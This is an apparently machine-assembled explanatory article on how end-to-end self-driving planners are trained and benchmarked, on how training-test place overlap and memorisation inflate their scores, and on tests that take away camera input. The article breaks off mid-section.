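# How end-to-end driving planners handle traffic situations they have rarely seen, and how to test it

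## How end-to-end planners are trained and scored

An end-to-end driving planner is a neural network that turns sensor input, mostly camera images, into a path for a car to follow. Conventional self-driving software divides that work among separate modules. One detects objects, the next predicts where they will go, and a third, often a body of hand-written rules, plans a path around them. An end-to-end planner may contain similar stages, but training adjusts them all together to improve the final plan. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) dates the idea to 1988, when a small network called ALVINN produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder.

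The best of these planners now score close to a human driver on some benchmarks, but they can also make mistakes that a learner driver would not. In *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), one of them detected a vehicle blocking the road and drove into it at full speed. To understand how both can be true, we need to know what the planners learn from and what the scores measure.

### Learning by imitation

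In the benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced, for example, a planner receives images from eight cameras around the car and, optionally, a LiDAR scan (distances measured by laser). It may also use up to three earlier frames, half a second apart. The planner also receives the ego status, which consists of a navigation command such as "left" or "straight" and the speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle, the car that the planner drives. It outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions and headings for the next four seconds. A separate controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake.

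Most planners learn to produce such trajectories by imitation learning: they copy an expert. In recordings from real roads the expert is a human driver. In a simulator it is usually another program, one that reads the true position of every object directly from the simulator. The commonest form, behaviour cloning, minimises an average over all recorded frames:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\,a_i\big)$$

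Here $s_i$ is the sensor input and ego status at frame $i$, $a_i$ is what the expert did next, $\pi_\theta$ is the planner with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures how far the plan is from the expert's action. In *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues trained the planner TransFuser with the absolute difference between the planned and recorded trajectories as $\ell$. They added terms for detecting vehicles and mapping the road.

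The imitation term does not include the expert's reasons for braking or swerving. If a cue in the image regularly accompanies the right action, a planner can lower its loss by relying on that cue, even if it isn't the reason for the action. Chen and colleagues call this causal confusion, and the cue is a shortcut. They also describe covariate shift. The formula treats frames as independent, but on the road each error changes what the cameras show next and may take the car into positions that the expert never recorded.

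### Why rare frames barely count

Suppose that 300 of 1,000,000 training frames show a blocked lane, and that the planner's error on those frames is ten times the usual. With the usual error set to 1, their share of the total loss is

$$\frac{300\times 10}{300\times 10+999{,}700\times 1}=\frac{3{,}000}{1{,}002{,}700}\approx 0.3\%$$

Halving the error on every blocked-lane frame would reduce the total error by 0.15%. A 0.15% improvement on ordinary driving, too small for passengers to notice, would reduce it by the same amount.

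The frames are also not very varied, because many come from the same encounter. At two frames per second, a common rate for these datasets, 300 frames cover two and a half minutes, or perhaps fifteen ten-second encounters. A large network may well fit all fifteen, but many different rules would fit them too, including crude ones such as "steer left when there are orange cones ahead".

The figures above are invented, but the proportion is realistic. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at Waymo, the robotaxi company, for unusual and demanding situations. Automatic filters narrowed these to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. This percentage is based on miles, not frames. The selected miles cover eleven categories, from construction sites to animals and furniture on the road, so any single kind of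 situation is rarer still.

### Recorded drives and simulated drives

Three of the most important benchmarks for planners use recordings from real roads. nuScenes began as a dataset for detecting objects, and the car drives straight in about 75% of its scenarios. nuPlan is much larger and includes a simulator, which gives planners the positions of objects but no camera images. NAVSIM builds on OpenScene, a version of nuPlan reduced to 120 hours at two frames per second.

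On NAVSIM's unfiltered data, a dummy driver that keeps its speed and heading constant scores 79%, compared with 91% for the human driver. NAVSIM therefore removes frames where the dummy scores above 80%, as well as frames where the human scores below 80%, mostly because of faulty annotations. On the remaining frames, the dummy scores 22% and the human 95%. The filtered dataset has about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing.

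CARLA is a driving simulator with artificial towns, traffic and weather. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to provide a training set of 2 million frames and a test of 220 routes, each about 150 metres long. The routes cover 44 scenario classes (types of situation, such as a construction site in the lane or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car). Each class has five routes, set in different towns and weather conditions. The training set covers the same 44 classes.

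### Comparing a plan with a recording

In an open-loop test the planner receives a recorded frame and returns a plan that nobody carries out. The usual score is the average displacement error, the mean distance in metres between planned positions $\hat p_t$ and the positions $p_t$ that the human driver reached:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert_2$$

Researchers often add a collision rate, the share of plans that would overlap another object in the recording. Dauner and colleagues warn that researchers using nuScenes compute both figures differently. They average over time in different ways, leave out different objects and frames, and detect collisions on grids of different resolutions. Figures from two papers may therefore not be comparable.

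More seriously, displacement error is a poor measure of safety around obstacles. If the human driver passed a stopped van on the left, a planner that waits behind the van gets a large error, even though waiting is safe. The error is small if the planner follows the human's path but passes half a metre closer to the van, where it may scrape it. And when most of the data is straight driving, a planner can score well by continuing the car's past motion, even without cameras.

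Results from Bench2Drive support this. UniAD, a much-cited planner from 2023, had an average error of 0.73 metres, while the version of TCP, a simpler planner, without extra guidance from the expert had an average error of 1.96 metres. When the two planners drove, TCP completed 20% of the routes without a fault and UniAD completed 16%.

### Simulating four seconds

NAVSIM takes a middle course. The planner still sees one real scene and commits to one plan, but a simple vehicle model then carries out that plan for four seconds on a map of the scene. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. The result is the PDM score (PDMS), named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner:

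$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

The first two factors, NC and DAC, multiply a weighted average of the other terms. NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 after hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.5 after one collision with a static object such as a traffic cone. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route relative to what the rule-based planner could safely cover. TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision. C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits.

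When a lane is blocked, a plan that hits a parked car scores 0, and one that knocks over a cone scores at most 0.5. A plan that stops smoothly and stays put scores 7/12, or 0.58, if the rule-based planner finds a way round. NAVSIM therefore scores stopping above a collision, but four seconds is too short to show whether the planner would ever get past the obstacle.

PDMS is computed for each scene and then averaged, and *S2Planner* (2026) cautions against putting averaged subscores into the formula instead. For the dummy driver on NAVSIM's filtered training scenes, averaged subscores would give a PDMS of 18.5, while the true average is 22.4.

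Version 2 of the benchmark has an extended score, EPDMS. According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), it adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multiplied factors, and lane keeping and a second comfort term to the average. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), a planner loses no points on any item that the human driver also violated, which matters when the only way past an obstacle breaks a rule. Version 2 also adds artificial follow-up scenes with the car shifted or rotated to test whether a planner can recover, but the planner still never revises a plan while carrying it out.

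Scores on the first version are nearing their ceiling. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a PDMS of 94.6 for its camera-based planner, compared with 89.1 for the rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene. The human driver scored 94.9 on the filtered training scenes.

### Letting the planner drive

In a closed-loop test the planner drives. The simulator carries out each plan for a moment, moves the traffic in response, renders new images and passes them to the planner, so that small errors can grow. Bench2Drive tests planners this way and reports two main figures. The success rate is the share of routes completed in time without any infraction. The driving score is

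$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\prod_{j}p_{ij}$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed and each infraction multiplies it by a penalty $p_{ij}$: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for another object, 0.70 for a red light. Jia and colleagues give the example of a car that completes 90% of a route. It scores 90 with no red light run, 63 with one and 44.1 with two.

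A planner's driving score and success rate can differ sharply. If it scrapes a parked car and then finishes the route, it gets a driving score of 60 on that route but a success rate of zero. For stationary obstacles, the success rate is more informative.

The rules for calculating a driving score also vary. The multiplied penalties come from *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, which covers CARLA's public competition. Entrants found that they could gain by ending a route early, because each further infraction cut the score so steeply. In March 2025 CARLA changed the rule and advised against comparing old scores with new ones. The penalty factor is now $1/(1+\sum_j c_j n_j)$, where $n_j$ counts infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their weight. A completed route with two vehicle collisions scores 36 under the old rule and about 42 under the new one. Bench2Drive still multiplies penalties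 but offers two treatments of slow driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites scores for the planner Hydra-NeXt of 65.89 under the stricter treatment and 73.86 under the more lenient one.

Even in closed-loop tests, the planner may not control all of the steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller often replaces a planner's steering with a shallower angle toward the next route point, which can correct drift but also cancel a swerve around an obstacle. When they turned this replacement off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while the score of VAD, a planner of similar design, barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). Under the default settings, a dummy planner that ignored all sensors and steered toward the route points scored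 48.57. Ten routes is a small sample, but a drop as large as UniAD's is hard to attribute to chance, so Bench2Drive scores are difficult to interpret without knowing which controller was used.

Wang and colleagues compared planners' published closed-loop driving scores with their published displacement errors and PDMS results. Displacement error had no reliable relation to driving score across seven planners. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the pairs they print give a value closer to −0.14. PDMS predicted driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. This is good evidence that PDMS can rank planners on ordinary benchmark routes. It does not extend to unfamiliar situations, because the driving scores come from Bench2Drive, whose scenario classes also appear in its training data.

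### Rare, difficult, memorised, understood

Rarity and difficulty are different properties. A parked car that half blocks a quiet street is easy for a person to handle, yet a set of recorded drives may contain hardly any examples. Left turns across dense oncoming traffic are difficult but happen all day. NAVSIM's filter selects for difficulty, in the narrow sense that driving straight on fails, while Xu and colleagues selected for rarity. Rarity also depends on the training set. Bench2Drive spreads its 13,638 training clips about evenly over the 44 classes, so a planner trained on all of them has seen about 310 clips of a car parked in the lane, even though that situation may be rare in a log of real driving.

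A good score can therefore have two explanations, memorisation or understanding. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that success on situations seen in training can reflect memorisation. Here, memorisation means success that depends on resemblance to particular training places, objects or scenario layouts. Understanding means behaviour that follows the facts that matter for driving, above all which space is free and which is blocked, even when the familiar cues change. Both terms describe what a planner does under specified changes and imply nothing about inner experience.

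A planner that has memorised a response to construction cones and one that understands obstacles can both steer reliably around cones in their lane, so no number of such routes can distinguish them. They can differ when the scene changes. If a sofa of the same width replaces the cones, the planner that understands will steer around it, while the one that has memorised may drive into it. If the cones are instead moved to the next lane, where they block nothing, the planner that has memorised may swerve anyway rather than drive on as it should. A planner can also combine memorisation and understanding. For example, it might respond correctly to a vehicle of any shape in its path but still treat cones as a signal to change lanes.

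## Checking whether test places and situations were in the training data

If a test contains only familiar situations, a high score is weak evidence that a planner can handle unfamiliar ones. An assessment should therefore begin by comparing the test with the training data. The two can overlap in the kinds of situation they contain, such as a parked car in the lane, and in their locations. A tester can measure both kinds of overlap from the data alone.

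### Overlap of situations

CARLA benchmarks create their situations with scripts. The script for a construction site, for instance, places a warning sign and traffic cones from the simulator's library in the lane ahead of the ego vehicle. Developers record the expert's training drives with these scripts, and the benchmark then tests the planner with the same ones. A test route may be in a different town or have different weather, but the scenario class, the objects and their layout stay largely the same.

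Every scenario class in the Bench2Drive test also appears in training, but objects and layouts need a separate check. If a sofa blocked the lane where training scenarios had cones, only the object would be new. If the cones stood at an unusual angle or reached further into the next lane, only the layout would be new. Gerstenecker and colleagues built routes that depart from CARLA's standard objects and layouts because the standard routes test neither change.

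Recordings from real roads have no scripts, so someone has to decide what counts as the same kind of situation. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which deals with predicting how road users will move, gives a general recipe. A function $c$ turns each recorded scenario $s$ into a description, and a function $f$ uses that description to assign the scenario to one of two sets:

$$f(c(s))\in\{\text{seen},\ \text{unseen}\}$$

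The model is trained only on the seen set and tested on the unseen set. To apply this to planners, $c$ could record whether a stationary object blocks the ego vehicle's lane, and $f$ could move every such scenario to the unseen set. This requires no new recordings, and the format and quality of the data stay the same. However, the split is only as accurate as $c$. If $c$ detects parked cars but misses rubbish bins, some scenarios with blocked lanes will remain in the training data.

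### Overlap of places

Places are easier to compare, because driving datasets usually store the car's position for each frame. The overlap is the share of test scenes that have a training scene nearby:

$$O(r)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{j\in R}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\le r\Big]$$

$T$ is the set of test scenes, $R$ is the set of training scenes, and $x_i$ is the car's position in scene $i$. The term in the sum is 1 if the nearest training scene is within $r$ metres and 0 otherwise.

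*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) measured this overlap for the first version of NAVSIM with $r$ set to 4 metres, roughly the width of a lane. 89.6% of the test scenes had a training scene within that distance. For the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a planner, the figure was 83.8%. For nuScenes, the paper cites an earlier estimate of about 85% overlap between training and test data.

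Distance alone can overstate how similar two scenes are, because a car going the other way sees a different view. For their closer analysis, Poh and colleagues therefore counted a place as visited only if a training scene was within 5 metres and the car's heading differed by no more than 15 degrees.

Overlap between training and test places could help a planner because roads hardly change between drives. A planner that has learned to associate a particular hotel entrance with a left bend may steer left there without detecting the bend itself in the images. This is valuable on NAVSIM, where a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero.

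### Training and testing on separate streets

To find out whether planners exploit the overlap, Poh and colleagues divided each of NAVSIM's four cities into regions and assigned every region to training, validation or testing. This cut the overlap between test and training scenes from 89.6% to 0.2%. Each set still includes all four cities, and the researchers spread intersections, roundabouts and hotel drop-off zones across the three sets. They then trained each planner once on the original split and once on the geographic one.

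When each version was tested on its own split, DiffusionDrive, a planner that uses cameras and LiDAR, scored only 2.1 points lower on the geographic split, and a planner without sensors scored 2.3 points higher. These differences are hard to interpret because the two tests contain different scenes, and one may be easier. Poh and colleagues therefore scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had been trained on. The version from the original split had often been trained on other drives through the same place, while the version from the geographic split had not.

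| Planner | Input | PDMS, original split | PDMS, geographic split | Loss | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | cameras, LiDAR | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | cameras | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
| DrivoR | cameras | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP | ego status, past path | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

DrivoR, the camera-based planner from *Driving on Registers*, is among the leaders on NAVSIM. Ego-MLP cannot recognise a place because it receives only the ego status and the car's past path. Its loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates the effect of other differences between the two training sets, such as their mix of cities. Subtracting it leaves a loss of between 2 and 4.5 points for the planners with sensors. This is a rough estimate, since a planner with cameras may react differently to a changed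 mix of cities.

The pattern across places is more convincing than the averages. Of the 7,941 scenes, 6,769 are at places that a training drive in the original split had visited, and the other 1,172 are at unvisited places. When DiffusionDrive trained on the geographic split instead, its score fell by 6.9 points at visited places and 0.7 at unvisited ones. DrivoR's fell by 4.0 points at visited places and 0.3 at unvisited ones. If the geographic split just provided worse training data, both planners should have lost about as much at unvisited places as at visited ones. The loss was largest where a training drive had come within 2 metres, and beyond 5 metres Poh and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero.

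Latent TransFuser lost 5.0 points at visited places but gained 2.8 at unvisited ones. The gain comes from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. The geographic training set has about 50% more Singapore scenes, which may have helped, but a direct test of this was inconclusive.

The overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser three times on each split, and for both planners, every run of the original version did better than every run of the other version. The evidence for DrivoR is weaker because it was trained only once per split and showed no clear effect of visited places in Boston.

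DiffusionDrive gained about as much from training on other scenes at the same place as from training on the test scene. On scenes that only the original version had trained on, it scored about 7 points higher than the other version, and its advantage was almost the same on new scenes at places in its training data. Removing test scenes that also appear in the training data is therefore not enough if other drives along the same street remain there.

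### How the points are lost

Most of the loss comes from plans that fail completely. The average PDMS equals the share of scenes with a score above zero multiplied by the average score in those scenes. For DiffusionDrive this gives

$$0.946\times 92.5\approx 87.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.894\times 91.1\approx 81.4$$

for the original and the geographic split. If only the share of zero scores had changed, the result would have been $0.894\times 92.5\approx 82.7$. The additional zeros thus account for about four fifths of the loss. A tester who looks only at the average would see a planner that drives slightly worse everywhere, when in fact it drives almost as well in most scenes and fails in twice as many.

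A plan can score zero without being dangerous. On a narrow street in Pittsburgh, both DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser planned a path a few decimetres too far left after training on the geographic split, and their scores fell from 0.98 to 0. About half of the points DrivoR lost came from plans that left the road by less than half a metre, so part of what it had memorised may be the exact position of the road edge. DiffusionDrive made more serious errors. Almost half of the points it lost came from leaving the road by half a metre or more, and it lost another 1.4 points to collisions on the road, compared with 0.5 for the planner without sensors.

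### Maps of roads that the cameras cannot see

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser are also trained to map their surroundings. About 65% of the mapped area is not visible to the car, because it is either outside every camera image or hidden behind something. A planner that relies on its cameras should map this area less accurately than the visible part.

Poh and colleagues measured accuracy by intersection over union, which is the area where the drawn and true maps overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect map scores 1. After training on the original split, DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 for visible road and 0.65 for invisible road. It drew the centre lines of invisible lanes slightly better than those of visible lanes (0.35 and 0.32). After training on the geographic split, it scored 0.48 for invisible road and 0.10 for the centre lines of invisible lanes. Roads often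 continue in a predictable way, so a planner can guess part of their course, but centre lines are harder to guess.

Both planners use only the current frame, so neither could have detected the hidden road in an earlier one. The information must have come from training drives through the same place. In one scene, the planners trained on the original split even left out an area that looked drivable in the images but was missing from the dataset's map, apparently because they had learned the mistake in the labels.

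The mapping task does not seem to cause the memorisation. When Poh and colleagues removed it, DiffusionDrive lost almost as many points as before (5.5, compared with 5.6) and Latent TransFuser lost more (5.8, compared with 3.5), though they trained each version only once. DrivoR has no mapping task and still lost 3.4 points, so a planner can evidently memorise places by learning to imitate trajectories.

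The effect on planning was proportionally larger on nuScenes. SparseDrive, a planner that maps the road and detects other vehicles before planning, had a collision rate of 0.08% on the original split and 0.79% on a geographic split. Its average displacement error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, and its mapping score fell by 59%.

### The dispute over Pittsburgh

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) concluded, by contrast, that memorised geography was unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance. They had built a version of DrivoR that scores well on NAVSIM using stored impressions of earlier drives instead of camera images, so they tested whether the ordinary DrivoR also relies on memorised places. On Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM's second version, the ordinary DrivoR scored 42.7 EPDMS when Pittsburgh was removed from its training data, compared with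 39.0 when Pittsburgh was included.

Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes from the first version of NAVSIM. When Pittsburgh was left out of the training data, DiffusionDrive's PDMS there fell from 85.8 to 75.0 and Latent TransFuser's from 79.4 to 68.8. Both planners lost less than one point in the other cities. The planner without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so the city's typical speeds or manoeuvres may explain some of the drop but not most of it.

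The scenes used could explain the difference. In the artificial follow-up scenes of NAVSIM's second version, the car starts away from the recorded path and a renderer supplies the view. A memorised path may be of little use from there, and rendering flaws may make the place harder to recognise. But the recorded scenes also count towards the combined score. On those scenes alone, Poh's two planners lost 16 and 19 points of EPDMS when trained without Pittsburgh. If DrivoR had lost as much on them, its combined score could hardly have risen unless it did much better in the artificial scenes.

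Of the three planners that use sensors, DrivoR lost the least under the geographic split, so it may depend less on memorised places than the other two. It still lost 9.1 points of PDMS at visited places in Pittsburgh when it was trained on the geographic split, even though that split includes training drives from other parts of the city.

Random variation between training runs may have contributed as well. DrivoR's gain of 3.7 points in Pittsburgh is probably at least partly chance, since leaving the city out of training is unlikely to improve driving there. In Poh's experiment, Latent TransFuser's loss in Pittsburgh ranged from 5.4 to 14.8 points, depending on the training runs compared. With this much variation, a single comparison could miss a moderate loss, although it would probably not miss one of 11 points.

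The two teams may also have removed different amounts of data. Löwens and colleagues report keeping about 80% of the training set, while Poh and colleagues kept 77,269 of 85,109 scenes, or 91%. This makes the disagreement harder to explain, since removing more data should have hurt DrivoR's performance more.

DrivoR still scores 89.7 after training on the geographic split, so memorised places cannot be the main source of its performance on NAVSIM, as Löwens and colleagues also concluded. But the 3.4-point drop is large for this benchmark. Their paper lists scores for DrivoR and two other leading planners that are within 0.3 points of each other, so a planner could rank above another because it memorised streets slightly better.

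Poh and colleagues provide the stronger evidence for recorded scenes because they repeated the training, included a planner that cannot recognise places, and showed that the loss occurs where training drives had passed. The question is still open for re-rendered scenes. Settling it would require training DrivoR several times with and without the Pittsburgh data and reporting the results for recorded and re-rendered scenes separately.

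### Leaving out a whole town or city

In CARLA, Löwens and colleagues again found no sign that DrivoR relied on memorised places. They removed Town11 and Town13 from Bench2Drive's training data and tested the planner on the routes in those towns, about a quarter of the benchmark. Its driving score was 61.0 with the towns in training and 61.2 without them, and its success rate rose from 24.1% to 27.7%, a difference of about two routes.

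A drop in performance in such a test would not alone have proved memorisation, because leaving out a town can also make the training data less diverse. Removing an equally large and varied set of drives from other towns instead, and comparing the results, would help separate the two explanations.

Real cities differ in more ways than simulated towns. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) trained a planner called LAW on nuScenes recordings from Boston and tested it without further training (zero-shot) in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Its average displacement error was 0.60 metres in Boston and 5.86 metres in Singapore, almost ten times as large, and its collision rate rose about nineteenfold. When the planner was trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, the error grew by only 28%.

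The tenfold increase is not typical of all planners. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a similar test of SparseDrive, which was also trained only on Boston data. Its error was 0.61 metres in Boston, almost the same as LAW's, and about twice that in three districts of Singapore (1.06 to 1.32 metres). Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. That is 10 to 51 times higher, but mainly because the Boston rate was close to zero, so the absolute figures are more useful here than the ratios.

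Much of LAW's failure seems to come from its image network. The version above used one trained to classify labelled photographs. When Naeinian and colleagues instead used one trained on nuScenes images without labels, the planner's error was only 20% higher in Singapore than in Boston. When both versions were trained and tested on the two cities together, their errors were 0.69 and 0.61 metres, so the ordinary test barely showed how differently they would perform in a new city. However, nuScenes includes images of both cities, so before calling the better result zero-shot, one should check whether the image network was trained on images from Singapore.

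Naeinian and colleagues caution that each result comes from a single training run and that they did not separate the effects of weather, lighting and season from those of the city. A later abstract of *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* leaves out the two large ratios and describes the degradation as "severe".

They also trained planners on one NAVSIM city at a time and tested them on the other three. With an ordinary image network, the planner trained on Boston did best, with an average PDMS of 56.8, and the one trained on Singapore did worst, with 48.9. Singapore provides the least training data, about 6 hours, and is the only one of the four cities with left-hand traffic. Either or both could contribute to its poor result. The Boston planner transferred better than the Las Vegas planner, although Boston provides about 12 hours of data and Las Vegas about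 73, so the amount of training data did not determine how well a planner did in other cities. Each planner was tested on a different set of three cities, so small differences in score are hard to interpret.

Left-hand traffic need not be an obstacle in itself for a driving policy trained on right-hand traffic. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a policy that learns through self-play on road maps, without imitating human drivers. A version trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, while one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The policy seems to have learned to follow the lanes in front of it, whichever side they are on. The result shows that a learned policy can transfer across driving sides, but not that today's end-to-end planners do, because driving with cameras is a different task.

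Planners can fail in a new city even when they receive the true positions of objects instead of sensor data. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested such "privileged" planners, which had trained on nuPlan's American and Singaporean data, in 1,182 scenarios converted from drone recordings. Of these scenarios, 1,002 come from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen and Berlin, and 180 from San Francisco. In each one, the planner controls one of the recorded cars. The scores of planners that had learned by imitation fell by up to 76%, while the score of a planner that had learned by trial and error in simulation fell less. A rule-based planner made less progress than before but had the fewest collisions.

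Poor vision cannot explain the drop, and the planners received a map in a familiar format. Strict scoring cannot explain it either, because Canevaro and colleagues loosened several limits for these scenarios. They allowed a car to stray 3 metres from the drivable area, compared with 0.3 metres in nuPlan. Three metres is nearly the width of a lane, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a planner stays on the road.

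*Shift & Drift* is good evidence that high nuPlan scores do not carry over to busy European streets, but it can't separate the effect of new places from that of new situations, because its scenarios combine unfamiliar streets, European driving habits and many more pedestrians and cyclists. Several scenarios can also come from the same few seconds of traffic, with a different car as the ego vehicle each time, so there are fewer independent situations than scenarios.

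### New places with familiar situations

A geographic split has the opposite limitation, because it changes the places but keeps the situations. Poh and colleagues deliberately gave the training and test sets similar kinds of road and manoeuvre. Such a test can reveal whether a planner needs to know the street. But if nothing blocks the lane in either set, a planner could lose no points and still drive into an obstacle, such as a sofa, in its lane. Löwens and colleagues raise the related objection that, on an unknown street, a planner can still read the road layout from its cameras and score well without reacting to the traffic.

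Another test keeps the cities the same but changes the situations. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, a set of 80 hand-built rare scenarios set in nuPlan's American and Singaporean cities. Neither the rule-based nor the learned planners could drive through them safely, so being in familiar cities was evidently not enough. However, 80 scenarios are too few to compare planners precisely.

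Developers could also train a planner without one scenario class, such as construction sites, and then test it on that class. For comparison, they would need a second planner trained with the same number of ordinary drives removed, since a lower score might otherwise only reflect the smaller training set. They would also have to search the remaining data for scenes similar to the missing class, such as a broken-down car behind a row of cones.

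This method can only hold out situations that someone has already recorded or scripted. If a dataset has no scenes with a sofa in the road, no split of it will produce a test with one, so the tester has to add the sofa.

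## Taking the camera images away

Before adding anything to a scene, a tester should check how much a planner's score depends on observing the scene. The simplest way is to remove the camera images. If the score hardly changes, it is not evidence that the planner used the images or that it would detect a sofa in its lane.

Researchers remove the camera images in two ways. Some train a planner that never receives images. Its score is a lower bound on how well a planner can do on the benchmark without them, since a better camera-free planner might score higher. Others replace the images given to an already trained planner with blank ones, which shows how much that planner depends on its cameras. However, blank images are unlike anything in the training data, so they may confuse the planner as well as deprive it of information.

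A large drop in score without the camera images can be harder to interpret than a small one. The images show the road, the traffic and the traffic lights, as well as landmarks that the planner may have memorised, and losing any of these could explain the drop.

### Planning from the car's own motion

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents AD-MLP, a small network that plans the car's path for the next three seconds without cameras or LiDAR. Its input is 21 numbers that encode the car's position and heading in four past frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

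On nuScenes, AD-MLP had an average displacement error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, one of the leading camera-based planners at the time. Its collision rate was slightly higher (0.19% versus 0.14%), but the difference is two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

The command partly revealed the path the model had to predict, because Zhai and colleagues followed common practice and set it to "left" or "right" if the recorded car moved more than 2 metres sideways in the next three seconds. But this explains little of the result, since the error without the command was 0.35 metres, still below VAD's. Acceleration mattered more, as adding it to the past path alone cut the error from 0.97 metres to 0.49.

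To see why acceleration helps so much, consider a car on a straight road with speed $v$ and constant acceleration $a$. After $t$ seconds it has travelled

$$x(t)=vt+\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

If the driver is braking at 2 m/s², a planner that assumes constant speed will be wrong by 9 metres after three seconds. A planner that uses the acceleration will be right for as long as the braking stays the same. The driver may be braking for a red light or a stopped car, but the planner can copy the braking without detecting either.

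Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, questioned the use of the past path because a human driver had produced it and other planners did not receive it. They removed it and called the resulting network Ego-MLP, which had an error of 0.35 metres on nuScenes. (The Ego-MLP that Poh and colleagues trained on NAVSIM does receive the past path.) VAD and UniAD did about as well only when their planning stage also received the ego status, with errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres. Without any ego status, their errors rose to 1.25 and 1.03 metres, worse than the 0.83 metres of a simple rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed.

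The straight-ahead rule does so well because 73.9% of the dataset is straight driving, by Li and colleagues' count. They also introduced a measure, the share of plans that cross the edge of the road, which depends more on the road layout. By this measure, Ego-MLP (2.93%) did worse than VAD (2.47%) and UniAD (1.59%), and the straight-ahead rule did much worse (8.62%).

Li and colleagues then gave blank images to an already trained VAD model that used ego status. Its object detection and road mapping scores fell to zero, but its average displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. The images still mattered in some scenes, since the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and the share of plans crossing the road edge rose from 2.47% to 3.71%.

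Halving the speed given to VAD while leaving the images intact raised its error to 3.19 metres. Any planner should plan a shorter path for a slower car, so this is weaker evidence of over-reliance on ego status than the result with blank images, which is a better test of whether VAD needed its cameras.

### Removing the easy scenes

In response to these results, NAVSIM filters out scenes that a driver could handle by keeping a constant speed and heading. The benchmark also takes the navigation command from the lanes on the map, so the command no longer reveals the recorded path.

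These changes made ego status much less useful. In *NAVSIM*, a network that received only speed, acceleration and the command had a PDMS of 65.6, while four planners with sensors scored between 83.4 and 84.0. Removing speed and acceleration had a much smaller effect than removing the sensors. TransFuser scored 81.8 on NAVSIM when trained without them, and between 83.3 and 84.4 in three training runs with them.

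AD-MLP also fails on Bench2Drive. *iPad* (2025), a paper on a camera-based planner, lists its displacement error as 3.64 metres, about five times UniAD's. AD-MLP's driving score was 18.05, and it completed no routes without a fault. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark that recreates real traffic in a simulator, AD-MLP had the highest displacement error of five planners and a success rate of 1%. So when the driving is varied enough, even displacement error can reveal the weakness of a planner without sensors.

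The networks without sensors lacked information about both the road and the traffic, and their low scores on NAVSIM could have come mostly from the missing road information. These results therefore do not show that a planner must observe the traffic to score well.

### Replacing current images with earlier drives

To separate the road from the traffic, Löwens and colleagues built MemoryDrivoR, the version of DrivoR that plans from stored impressions of earlier drives. It works as follows:

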